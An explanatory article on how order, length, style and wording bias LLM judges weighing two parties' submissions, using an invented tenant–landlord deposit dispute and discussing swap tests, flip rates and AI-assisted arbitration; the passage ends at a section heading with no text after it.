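# Order, length, style and framing biases when language models weigh competing submissions

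## How a language model is asked to weigh two submissions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it, and that responds to written instructions called prompts. An LLM judge is an LLM asked to score texts or choose between them. The texts can be two chatbots' answers to the same question, two summaries of one article, or the papers that two sides file in a dispute. In a dispute, each party's text is its submission, which may contain its account of the facts, its arguments, or both. The judge's verdict is its answer on who should prevail, which can be "neither" if the prompt allows it.

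Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that an LLM judge's verdict can depend on things that have no bearing on which text is right. These include the order of the two texts, their length, their polish and formatting, their resemblance to the judge's own prose, and the wording of the facts and the question. Anyone who asks a model to weigh two people's submissions makes a choice about each of these, often without noticing, and in a close case one of those choices could decide the outcome.

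### Origins in chatbot testing

Researchers began using language models as judges because the usual benchmarks were a poor measure of whether people liked a chatbot's replies to open-ended requests. Those benchmarks asked multiple-choice or short-answer questions, which a program can mark automatically. Human raters could judge open-ended replies, but slowly and at some expense. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used strong models such as GPT-4 in place of human raters and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories (MT-Bench) and gathered about 30,000 votes from a public site where users compared two anonymous chatbots (Chatbot Arena). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

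The first reports of bias date from the same months, and the models they tested are now outdated. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 all favoured one position and could all be misled by padding. They also suspected that some judges favoured their own answers, but could not establish it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that swapping two answers could overturn the result even though the prompt told the model not to let order affect its judgment.

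LLM judging has since become routine in evaluating models and in training them towards preferred answers, as *FairJudge* (2026) describes. Order still affects the verdicts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their choice in 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs.

### A dispute over a deposit

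The following dispute is an invention, small enough to keep in view while the choices multiply.

A tenant leaves a flat after two years. The landlord keeps the whole $1,800 deposit: $850 for a stained carpet, $700 for repainting and $250 for cleaning. The tenant wants all of it back. In a submission of 300 plain words with no headings, the tenant says that the stain was there before the tenancy began, that the marks on the walls are ordinary wear, and that the tenant cleaned the flat before handing over the keys.

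The landlord files 1,100 words, 800 more than the tenant, in formal language with headings and references to clauses of the lease. Some of the extra text gives information that the tenant does not answer. The tenant signed a move-in checklist that mentions no stain, and a painter's invoice gives a date and a price. Much of the rest restates the lease or repeats the same claim in other words. Nobody has established when the carpet was stained.

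### Four ways to put the question

The simplest method, which researchers call pairwise comparison, is to paste both submissions into one prompt and ask the model which is better or which party should win. One text has to come first, so a systematic preference for one position (position bias) can affect the result. Placing the texts side by side also makes differences in length or style conspicuous.

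Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that side-by-side comparison worsened LLM judges' existing preference for long answers and an authoritative tone, and that judges scoring each answer in isolation were less susceptible. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which researchers gave the weaker of two answers an assertive tone. Judges comparing the pair then picked the better answer substantially less often, while judges scoring the answers separately stayed about as accurate as before. Even when the researchers had matched two answers in quality, judges comparing them tended not to declare a tie. If these results carry over from chatbot answers to disputes, side-by-side comparison could favor a landlord who submits 1,100 confident words.

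Scoring each submission separately, or pointwise scoring, removes the first and second positions, but only if each submission has its own prompt. Wang and colleagues tested a template that asked for a mark from 1 to 10 for each answer, but it put both answers in the same prompt, and the marks still changed with the order. Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scoring may miss small differences and that its marks may shift when the judge model changes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reviews earlier research indicating that a text written to fool the judge succeeds more easily under separate scoring, which is a problem when both authors are trying to win.

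Separate scoring has a more basic problem in a dispute. A judge given only the landlord's submission doesn't have the tenant's different history of the stain, so it can score how convincing the landlord's account is but can't weigh it against the tenant's. Separate scores are therefore better as a check on a side-by-side verdict than as a replacement for one. Jeong and colleagues tried a compromise in which the judge reasons about each text independently and then compares them. This improved results on a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs and also beat separate scoring on MT-Bench.

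A third form is closer to what a court does. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave each model a summary of the facts, a statement of the central legal issue and one argument for each side, in random order. The prompt told the model to decide the case as a court in the relevant jurisdiction would, and to put only the name of the winning party on the last line. This is a forced choice, meaning that the model may not call a tie. Of about 24,000 trials, the researchers discarded 35 because no party's name was clear. They also noticed that the name on the last line occasionally seemed to contradict the reasoning above it, so anyone using this form should read both.

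Adding a statement of facts helps because the judge no longer has to piece the story together from two partisan accounts, but someone has to write that statement. In the experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the summaries from published judicial opinions, after courts had dealt with the facts. No court has dealt with the facts of the deposit dispute, so whoever summarises them must decide whether to call the mark on the carpet "stain", "damage" or "wear", and each word slightly favours one party. With this form, the order of the submissions and the skill of the two advocates can still affect the judgment, and so can the wording of the facts and the issue.

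Finally, the model can draft a settlement proposal, which gives a sum of money, perhaps with terms attached, and may not name a winner. Bias is harder to spot in this form because it can appear as a shift in the amount. Suppose the model proposes returning $1,000 when it reads the tenant's submission first and $800 when it reads the landlord's first. Both look like reasonable compromises, but the reading order has changed the amount by $200. The parties' opening demands may matter too. If a model tends to split the difference, a landlord can gain $200 by adding another $400 of doubtful cleaning charges.

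All four forms assume two submissions, which can be presented in two orders. Three submissions can be presented in six. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that position bias grows stronger when a judge ranks many texts together.

### What counts as bias

Bias, for these purposes, is a change of verdict caused by a feature that should not count.

An experiment can show whether a feature of the submissions changes the verdict. The experimenter alters only that feature and checks whether the verdict changes. Because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, the change has to be larger than repetition alone produces. One measure used for this is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a different party wins when the order of the submissions is reversed. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the feature should count, because an experiment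 can't determine that.

Order clearly should not affect the judgment, since appearing first in a prompt does not entitle a tenant to $1,800. It is much less clear whether length or style should.

Bias on this definition is also different from error. A judge that always sides with the first submission will be right whenever the deserving party comes first, and a judge with no detectable bias can still misread the lease. An unchanged verdict after the submissions are swapped is therefore evidence against order bias, but very little evidence that the verdict is correct.

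### Why disputes are harder than chatbot answers

Researchers in early work on LLM judges could usually check verdicts against known answers, as in mathematics, or against human preferences for open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the solutions it was judging misled it. Giving it a reference solution cut such failures from 14 in 20 judgments to 3 in 20. Human preference was a rough standard. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, three of the researchers rated 80 pairs of answers, and each agreed with the majority view only about 72% of the time on average.

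Disputes often have no known correct answer to score a model against. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases, which they define as ones where competent legal experts are likely to disagree, and found them by looking for appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. In such cases either answer may be defensible, so there is no ground truth. The deposit dispute does have a correct answer, because the stain either was or was not there on moving day, but no one in a position to decide knows it. An experimenter can show that the verdict changed with the order of the submissions and still not know which verdict was wrong.

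Presentation may also have the most influence in close cases. Wang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed GPT-4's verdict mainly when it had given them similar scores. I expect many of the disputes that people fail to settle between themselves are close, though this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

Length bias is difficult to test for when padding is mixed with useful detail. To test for a preference for padding alone, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything, and placed the new version before the original. A judge that rates the longer answer higher is clearly mistaken. The landlord's submission doesn't allow such a clean test because its 1,100 words contain both padding and evidence. Cutting it to 300 would make the two submissions equal in length, but might remove the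 checklist and the invoice, which are the landlord's best points. Detail can be a reason to believe someone, so a good judge would take it into account.

Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker whom both parties can persuade, but that the decision-maker should not favour a side for having the better advocate. They also distinguish a debate judge, who assesses the arguments, from a court, which has to answer the underlying question. A prompt that asks "Which text is better?" suits a comparison of two chatbot answers, since the text is the product. In the deposit dispute, the same prompt would lead the model to favour the landlord for writing well, when the tenant's clumsy paragraph may be the accurate one.

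### Where models already assess real disputes

Courts have mostly used language models as assistants and have rarely asked them who should win. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes IBM's work with regional courts in Germany on systems that range from case management to drafting judgments, and British government plans to use AI to help with research and case analysis in the Crown Courts. It also cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work.

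Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers disputes outside the courts, opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction cases with no oral hearing. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system was trained on the association's own construction awards and refined on examples labelled by experts. The service now also takes commercial cases, and both parties must opt in. Even if the deposit dispute qualified, it would be a poor candidate because filing a claim costs $2,500.

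The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set the order and deadlines for submissions. The claimant files first, with any written statement, evidence and legal authority. The respondent then has ten business days to file the same kinds of material in opposition, and the claimant has ten more to reply. A respondent with a counterclaim gets a further reply on it. The rules set no word limit, so here too one side's statement may be 300 words long and the other's 1,100. They also do not specify the order in which the model reads the two sides' submissions, which may differ from the order of filing.

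The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process in which the model first summarises each party's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check those summaries and can correct them. The model then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment. After that, it analyses the issues for a human arbitrator and drafts an award. Of the forms above, this is closest to deciding on facts plus two arguments, except that the model writes the statement of facts and the parties can object to it. The summaries may remove some differences in length and polish before the drafting begins, but they may also preserve those differences if a longer submission gets a longer summary.

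Accounts differ on how much of the decision the model makes. The AAA says a human arbitrator always decides the case, and the rules let the arbitrator approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. But under the same rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying the concept is to "let the AI lead". Both descriptions can be true, because the arbitrator is free to depart from the draft but starts from a document that already names an outcome.

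The American Arbitration Association (2026) also sells the Resolution Simulator, a tool for construction disputes launched in March. It uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator to produce a simulated decision from a single user's submissions. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as a non-binding aid to planning and settlement preparation. With one party there is no first or second position to favour, but there is also no opponent to contradict the user's account. If the landlord in the deposit dispute used such a tool, the forecast would leave out the tenant's account of the stain.

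In the two-party service, the parties see the summaries of their own case but never the model's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. Therefore only the association and its arbitrators, not a losing party, can compare the draft with the final award or check whether the draft would have been different if the model had read the submissions in the other order.

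## Testing whether presentation changes the verdict

Researchers use two basic tests to check whether presentation affects a judge. In the swap test, the judge reads the same two submissions in both orders, and its verdict should stay the same. In the controlled-pair test, the judge compares two texts that differ only in one irrelevant feature, such as formatting, and it should call a tie. Neither test requires knowing which submission deserves to win.

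### The swap test

To run the test on the deposit dispute, the tester puts the tenant's submission before the landlord's, asks for a verdict and records which party won. The tester then starts a new session, swaps the two submissions, leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged and asks again.

The record of each verdict should name the winning party rather than its position in the prompt. If the prompt labels whichever text comes first "A", then "A" means the tenant in one order and the landlord in the other, and a judge that answers "A" both times has given contradictory verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot replies, converts the verdict from the swapped order by changing A to B and B to A and leaving ties unchanged.

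In the prompts used for *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), the text shown first always carried the label "A", so a preference for the first slot would produce the same votes as a preference for the letter. In a dispute, it is easy to use the labels "tenant" and "landlord" instead and keep each label with its text when the order changes. But a preference for the word "tenant" would then look like a steady preference for the tenant, and swapping the order of the texts wouldn't reveal that the label was responsible.

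When ties are allowed, each swap pair has one of four outcomes, as classified by Alireza Zarei and colleagues in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. The table gives one example of each.

| Outcome | Verdict with the tenant first | Verdict with the landlord first |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | Tenant | Tenant |
| Same slot twice | Tenant | Landlord |
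| Tie in one order only | Tie | Landlord |
| Tie in both orders | Tie | Tie |

Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise each of 200 science articles that the Guardian published between July and October 2025. To limit the effect of length on the comparisons, a word-counting program sent drafts back for revision until they were within 10% of a target length, which was a tenth of the article's length. Four of the 800 summaries never met this requirement. Each article's four summaries made six pairs, for a total of 1,200. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 each judged every pair in both orders. The researchers ran the comparisons with the article before the summaries and after them, and with and without "Equal" as a permitted answer.

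How a researcher counts ties can reverse the conclusion. When GPT-5-mini saw the article first and had to pick a winner, it chose the same slot in both orders in 27.1% of pairs. Allowing "Equal" as an answer cut that share to 12.8%, but in another 26.4% of pairs the model called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Counting both kinds of disagreement, the share of inconsistent pairs rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

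The flip rate counts only the 12.8% of pairs in which a different text won. Zarei and colleagues call the wider figure total order disagreement. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) also use the wider figure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. The two figures are equal under forced choice because there are no ties.

A low figure on either measure can also be worthless, because a judge that answers "Equal" to every pair never contradicts itself but also never picks a winner. Zarei and colleagues therefore also report winner coverage, the share of pairs with a consistent winner. For GPT-5-mini in the example above, it was 48.2%.

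### How often the verdict flips, and in which direction

A flip rate measures how often verdicts reverse, but not in which direction. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 LLM judges and proposed reporting three numbers together.

Repetition stability measures how consistently the judge answers when given the same prompt several times. For each prompt, the researchers calculate the share of calls that gave the most common answer, then average these shares across prompts. A value of 1 means the judge never changed its answer to a repeated prompt.

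Position consistency is the share of swap pairs in which the same submission wins in both orders or both orders end in a tie. Under forced choice, it equals 1 minus the flip rate.

Preference fairness measures direction, and despite its name the best score is 0. Let f be the share of all pairs in which the judge favoured the first slot, and s the share in which it favoured the second. (A tie in one order counts towards whichever slot won in the other.) The published formula multiplies each share by its portion of the inconsistent pairs and subtracts:

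s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s) = (s² − f²)/(f + s) = s − f

A final step rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. If s − f can already take every value in that range, this step changes nothing, and the score is the second-slot share minus the first-slot share. A negative score means that the judge tends to favour the submission it reads first.

Suppose a judge decides 100 swap pairs by forced choice. In 70 pairs the same party wins both times. In 22 the first slot wins twice, and in 8 the second slot wins twice. The flip rate is (22 + 8)/100, or 30%.

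The first-slot rate is the share of all 200 verdicts that go to the submission shown first. In 70 pairs, the same submission won in both orders, so each pair contributes one first-slot win. The 22 pairs in which the submission shown first won both times contribute two each, or 44 in total. The 8 pairs in which the submission shown second won both times contribute none. The rate is therefore (70 + 44)/200, or 57%.

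Now suppose the 30 inconsistent pairs split evenly, 15 and 15. First-slot wins then total 70 + 30 = 100, or half of 200.

| Measure | 22 first, 8 second | 15 first, 15 second |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Position consistency | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First-slot rate | 57% | 50% |
| Preference fairness | −0.14 | 0 |

The judge in the right-hand column would pass any check that measured only how often the first submission wins, even though the order would decide 30 of its 100 disputes. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) notes that, on multiple-choice questions, a model with no overall preference for a position may still give answers that depend on order, although a model whose answers never depend on order can't have such a preference.

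In the forced-choice results of Zarei and colleagues, swapping the order of the submissions changed GPT-OSS-120b's verdict on 25.2% of pairs when the article came first and 23.7% when it came last. With the article first, the model chose the first slot in both orders on 19.25% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 5.92%, giving a first-slot rate of about 57%. With the article last, those shares were 11.33% and 12.33%, and the first-slot rate was 49.5%. Someone who checked only the first-slot rate would have concluded that moving the article had removed the order effect, even though the share of changed verdicts fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

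Under forced choice, the first-slot rate always equals ½ + (f − s)/2, so it gives the same information as preference fairness and a report needs only one of them. Without the flip rate, though, the report would leave out most of what a losing party would want to know.

Flip rates from small samples are imprecise. With 100 pairs, a measured flip rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The evidence for which slot is favoured is somewhat stronger in this example. If each inconsistent pair were equally likely to favour either slot, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time. A single dispute supplies only one swap pair, so it can't provide a meaningful flip rate.

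### The controlled-pair test

Swapping two texts changes only their order, but differences in length and style usually come with differences in substance, as in the landlord's submission. In a controlled-pair test, the experimenter therefore takes one text and writes a second version that differs only in the feature being tested. A consistent preference for either version is evidence of bias, provided that the two are otherwise equal.

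Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different work from the one by Shi and colleagues), built such pairs from 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction-following. There were 50 pairs of each of these kinds:

- For position, the two texts were identical.
- For length, an answer of about 64 words faced an expanded version that averaged 178 words and was meant to add no new facts.
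- For style, the same content appeared once in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and once as plain prose.
- For self-preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered the question under matching instructions.

Five models judged them: those two, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B. They could answer A, B or tie. Soumik scored each kind of bias as

b = P(prefers target) − P(prefers other)

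where the target is the version that a biased judge would favour: the first-shown text, the longer one, the formatted one or the one from the judge's own model family. The score runs from −1 to 1. If a judge picks the formatted version in 35 of 50 pairs, the plain version in 5 and a tie in 10, then b is 0.70 − 0.10, or +0.60. A negative score means that the judge prefers the opposite, for instance shorter texts.

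Opposite choices can cancel out in b, as they can in the first-slot rate. A judge that declares 50 ties scores 0, as does one that picks the longer text 25 times and the shorter text 25 times. Reports should therefore give the share of ties next to the score.

A judge that always answers "tie" would also score a perfect 0 on every kind of bias. To catch this, Soumik added 25 pairs in which a tie is wrong. Each pair contains a complete answer of about 485 words and a copy cut to about 40% of that length, and a good judge should prefer the complete one. Together, the two sets of length pairs can distinguish a judge that ignores only padding from one that also ignores useful detail.

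It is hard to make two versions that deserve a tie. In 16 of the 50 length pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score them by actual word count. In the style pairs, the formatted text originally always came first, which mixed style with position, so Soumik later had to add a mirrored copy of every pair. To check the style pairs, two people, one of them the author, read 30 of them. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would give. That is decent support for calling those pairs ties, though two readers are very few. The self-preference pairs are the weakest, because two models answering independently may differ in accuracy as well as in voice.

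I think identical texts are a poor test of position bias because a judge can detect and report that they match. All five judges scored 0.04 or less on them. But when Soumik ran GPT-4o on 400 ordinary pairs in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the share of ties rose from 4% to 21%. Soumik therefore distinguishes position bias, a lean towards one slot, from position sensitivity, a verdict that changes with the order. Position sensitivity appears only when the judge compares different texts of similar merit.

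In a dispute, the controlled-pair test also shows only which version of the landlord's submission the judge considers the better text, because the two versions can't oppose each other in a case. A closer test of whether style changes the verdict would pair the tenant's unchanged submission first with the landlord's original text and then with a plain rewrite, and see which party wins each time. Each party must keep the same slot in both runs, or the test will mix the effects of style and order.

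### Separating bias from random variation

Some flips in a swap test come from ordinary variation between identical calls, so the flip rate needs a baseline. Many systems have a temperature setting that controls the randomness in choosing each word. Setting it to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical comparisons to four judges ten times each at temperature 0. The chance that two calls disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable combination of judge and benchmark. Those figures may be too low, because the cloud service could sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again.

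If a judge making a forced choice gives its usual answer with probability p, and calls are independent, two identical calls disagree when only one of them gives the usual answer. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the total probability is 2p(1 − p). A judge that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will therefore give different answers on 18% of repeats.

However, p varies from case to case, and often only its average, p̄, is known. The expected disagreement then lies between 1 − p̄ and 2p̄(1 − p̄).

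The lower bound holds because the usual answer is by definition the more common of the two, so p is at least ½ in every case. Then 2p is at least 1, so 2p(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, and averaging over cases gives 1 − p̄. The upper bound holds because 2p(1 − p) = 2p − 2p², and the average of p² equals p̄² plus the variance of p, which is never negative. The average disagreement is therefore at most 2p̄ − 2p̄², which is 2p̄(1 − p̄).

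For p̄ = 0.9, the bounds are 10% and 18%. The judge reaches 18% if it is equally unsteady in every case, and 10% if it is perfectly steady in 80 cases out of 100 and tosses a coin in the other 20. These two judges have the same p̄ but would treat litigants very differently, because the second would give most of them the same verdict on a re-run and decide the remaining cases at random.

Real judges seem to fall between the extremes. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one benchmark, Ayyagari found average disagreement of 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where the judge ever changed its verdict. If the judge were equally inconsistent on each of those items and switched between only two answers, p̄ would be about 0.966 and the bounds about 3.4% and 6.5%, with the observed 4.9% near the middle. When ties are allowed, the lower bound still holds, but disagreement can exceed the upper bound because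 the judge can give a third verdict.

Testing a judge with only a few repeats makes it look steadier than it is. Shi and colleagues measured repetition stability from three calls per prompt at temperature 1. With two possible answers, at least two of the three calls always agree, so a judge that answered at random would average 0.75. GPT-4 scored 0.97, which corresponds to roughly 6% disagreement between two calls.

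Repeating the calls within each order, as well as swapping the order, shows how much of the flip rate comes from order. Let a and c be the probabilities that the tenant wins when the tenant's text comes first and second, respectively. The verdict flips between the two orders with probability a(1 − c) + c(1 − a). Two identical calls disagree with probability a(1 − a) + c(1 − c), averaged over the two orders. The flip rate minus this re-run rate is (a − c)², the square of the shift in probability that order causes. Over many cases, the difference is the average of these squares.

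Zarei and colleagues collected the data this calculation needs by repeating their test three times on 50 of the articles, with the summaries placed before the article. Under forced choice, GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between identical calls and flipped on 45% to 47% of swap pairs. Order accounts for nearly all of those flips, which imply a typical shift of about 0.67 in the probability that a given summary wins. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical calls and flipped on 21% to 26% of swap pairs. Chance alone would produce more than half of those flips, and the typical shift is about 0.3. That is still a large effect, but reporting the raw flip rate as position bias would exaggerate it.

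A judge can disagree with itself equally often in both orders and still favor one slot. For example, a judge that gave the first slot 90% of its verdicts would have a disagreement rate of 18% in each order. Ayyagari repeated 80 comparisons ten times in each order and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with itself at almost the same rate in both, 2.86% and 2.89%, but this doesn't rule out order bias. Better evidence against it is that the same competing model won overall in every run, whichever slot it occupied. But as he notes, that model was clearly stronger, which could have hidden an effect on closer pairs.

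Papers also define "flip rate" differently. Ayyagari uses it for disagreement between identical calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses it for the share of 50 repeats that differ from the majority, and reports an average of 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Those repeats presented the two texts in random order, so the figure combines random variation with any effect of position. Neither paper's flip rate is comparable with one from a swap test.

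### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

A judge that always ruled for the landlord without reading the submissions would have a flip rate of 0, perfect repetition stability and a preference fairness of 0. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to check whether the more consistent judges were also better.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges with correlated errors gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. If five models back the landlord's account of the stain, they may all have given too much weight to the same unsigned remark.

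Inconsistency is more informative about error, at least where one party is right. In a forced choice, a flipped pair contains exactly one wrong verdict, whichever party deserved to win. In the worked example, 30 flipped pairs mean at least 30 wrong verdicts out of 200, so the judge's accuracy can't exceed 85%. It could be far lower, since the verdicts in the 70 consistent pairs may also be wrong. This limit doesn't apply to appeals where either answer is defensible.

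Verdicts flip most often on close pairs, so a judge tested on them may look worse than a weaker judge tested on easy pairs. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), even a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on close pairs.

Easy cases can hide position bias. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran multiple-choice questions through every order of the answers and could detect position bias only where a model got roughly 60% to 95% of them right. Above that range, the models made too few errors to show a pattern, and Tamba argues that such a result should be reported as "not measurable" rather than "unbiased". The same caution applies when a vendor reports no flips on a set of one-sided disputes.

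## Choosing the order in which the submissions are shown

A tester has to choose whether the judge reads the tenant's or the landlord's submission first. In tests outside law, reversing the order of two texts has changed the verdict in anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the comparisons, depending on the judge, the texts and the prompt. The text shown first often has the advantage, but changing the prompt's layout can shift the advantage to the second. The tester therefore can't make the comparison fair by choosing one order, and has to run both to find out whether order affected the verdict.

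### How often order decides the result

Lech Mazur, posting as @LechMazur (2026), launched a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median judge changed its choice when the order was reversed in 45% of what Mazur calls decisive pairs, and the worst, GPT-5.4, did so in 66%. The version shown first won about 63% of the time. A judge that changed its choice in 45% of pairs and chose the first version 63% of the time would choose whichever version came first in both orders in 35.5% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders in 9.5%.

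Zarei and colleagues found similar results when they tested four judges on news summaries of matched length. When they had to pick a winner, the judges changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs after the order was swapped.

Soumik reported position-bias scores of 0.04 or less, which look like the opposite result, and suggests that better training has largely removed the problem. That explanation is hard to accept because Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer judges such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 flip often in the other two studies.

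Differences in the texts and the permitted answers explain the gap better. Soumik's judges only had to notice that the two texts were identical and call a tie. In Mazur's story pairs and the news summary pairs, the two texts differ slightly, so a judge has some reason to prefer one, but rarely a strong one. The summary judges had to name a winner even without a strong reason.

Soumik's 400 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers support this reading. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties raised GPT-4o's share of ties by 17 percentage points. It also raised the share for the other four judges, by about 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 for Llama 3.3-70B. Some of the increase is random variation, but the same judges had shown almost no position bias on identical texts.

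Older judges cover a similar range. Shi and colleagues tested judges on MT-Bench, where they had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the verdict on between 18% of pairs (GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 43% (Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro). On DevBench, a set of software development tasks where judges could declare a tie, Claude 3 Haiku gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23% of pairs.

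The summaries and stories were deliberately close, and many real disputes are not, so these percentages don't give the chance that order will decide the deposit dispute. But anyone who relies on a finding of "negligible" position bias should check whether the judge was comparing two different texts.

### When order matters most

Shi and colleagues found that judges contradict themselves most when the two competitors are evenly matched. They measured the gap between a chatbot and its opponent as the distance of the chatbot's overall win rate from 50%, counting every tie and every inconsistent pair as half a win. Position consistency rose as this gap grew.

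Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Let w be the share of pairs that the chatbot wins in both orders, l the share it loses in both, t the share tied in both and i the inconsistent share. The overall win rate is w + (t + i)/2. Because the four shares add up to 1, the gap between the win rate and ½ is |w − l|/2. Position consistency is w + l + t, which is at least |w − l|, or twice the gap. A chatbot with a 90% win rate has a gap of 0.4, so the judge's consistency must be at least 0.8 however biased the judge is.

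Judges contradicted themselves more when the two chatbots were equal. This is the informative part of the result, because the formula allows a judge to choose each chatbot in half the pairs and still be consistent.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, avoided this circularity by controlling how much evidence the model had. They took 7,609 Italian reading questions and tested five models, including Gemini 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B, in both orders under three conditions:

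- With low uncertainty, the model saw the passage, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one.
- With medium uncertainty, it saw the same two answers without the passage.
- With high uncertainty, it had to choose between two answers that had nothing to do with the question.

Position bias was nearly absent when the passage was provided and grew steeply as uncertainty rose. The researchers call the growth exponential, but three conditions without a numerical scale can't establish that. The high-uncertainty condition is also artificial because both answers are irrelevant, so neither could be right. The comparison between low and medium uncertainty is more useful for disputes because the two candidate answers stay the same and only the evidence is removed.

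Labruna and colleagues also used 807 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In each pair, one reply had persuaded the original poster and a similar one had not. Order effects were especially strong in subjective comparisons of this kind. Comparing two people's arguments is much closer to judging a dispute than answering a reading question is, but the researchers did not show the models the original post, which made the choice harder than it would be for a judge who has the lease.

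Together, these results suggest that order is most likely to affect the decision about the stain in the deposit dispute, because the parties contradict each other and nobody has established when it appeared. Order would probably matter less if the move-in checklist had described the carpet as clean and the tenant had signed it.

Similarity of wording is a poor guide to which pairs are at risk. Zarei and colleagues scored how alike in meaning the summaries in each pair were, and found a negligible difference between flipped pairs, which averaged 0.876, and consistent pairs, which averaged 0.868. All the summaries described the same articles at the same length, so they may have varied too little to reveal a pattern. Two texts can also be worded very differently and still be equally good, as the submissions of a plain-spoken tenant and a formal landlord might be.

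#### Breaking ties or overriding a preference

If a judge has no preference between two texts, letting order decide is arbitrary but does not make a better answer lose. It is worse if the judge slightly prefers one text and order makes it choose the other. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to tell these two cases apart by having GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés, and between wall colours for a child's room.

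Their numerical example also applies to the deposit dispute. Suppose the judge values the tenant's case at 5.0 and the landlord's at 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. With no randomness, the tenant wins when first (5.2 against 5.1) and the landlord wins when first (5.3 against 5.0), so the judge looks indifferent from its verdicts even though it values the landlord's case slightly more.

Suppose we now add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the value of the first text. The tenant wins 62.5% of runs when its text is first, and the landlord wins 87.5% when its text is first. Averaged over both orders, the landlord wins 62.5% of the time, so repeated runs reveal a slight lean toward the landlord that the effect of order had hidden.

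The colour experiment followed the same pattern. At temperature 0, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time at each of four quality levels. At temperature 1, models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

The researchers deliberately picked pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the 98% figure doesn't estimate how often order decides ordinary comparisons. Their evidence does show that a judge can have a real preference and still change its choice when the order is swapped. One flipped swap pair therefore doesn't show that the judge rates the tenant and the landlord equally.

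### Which slot has the advantage

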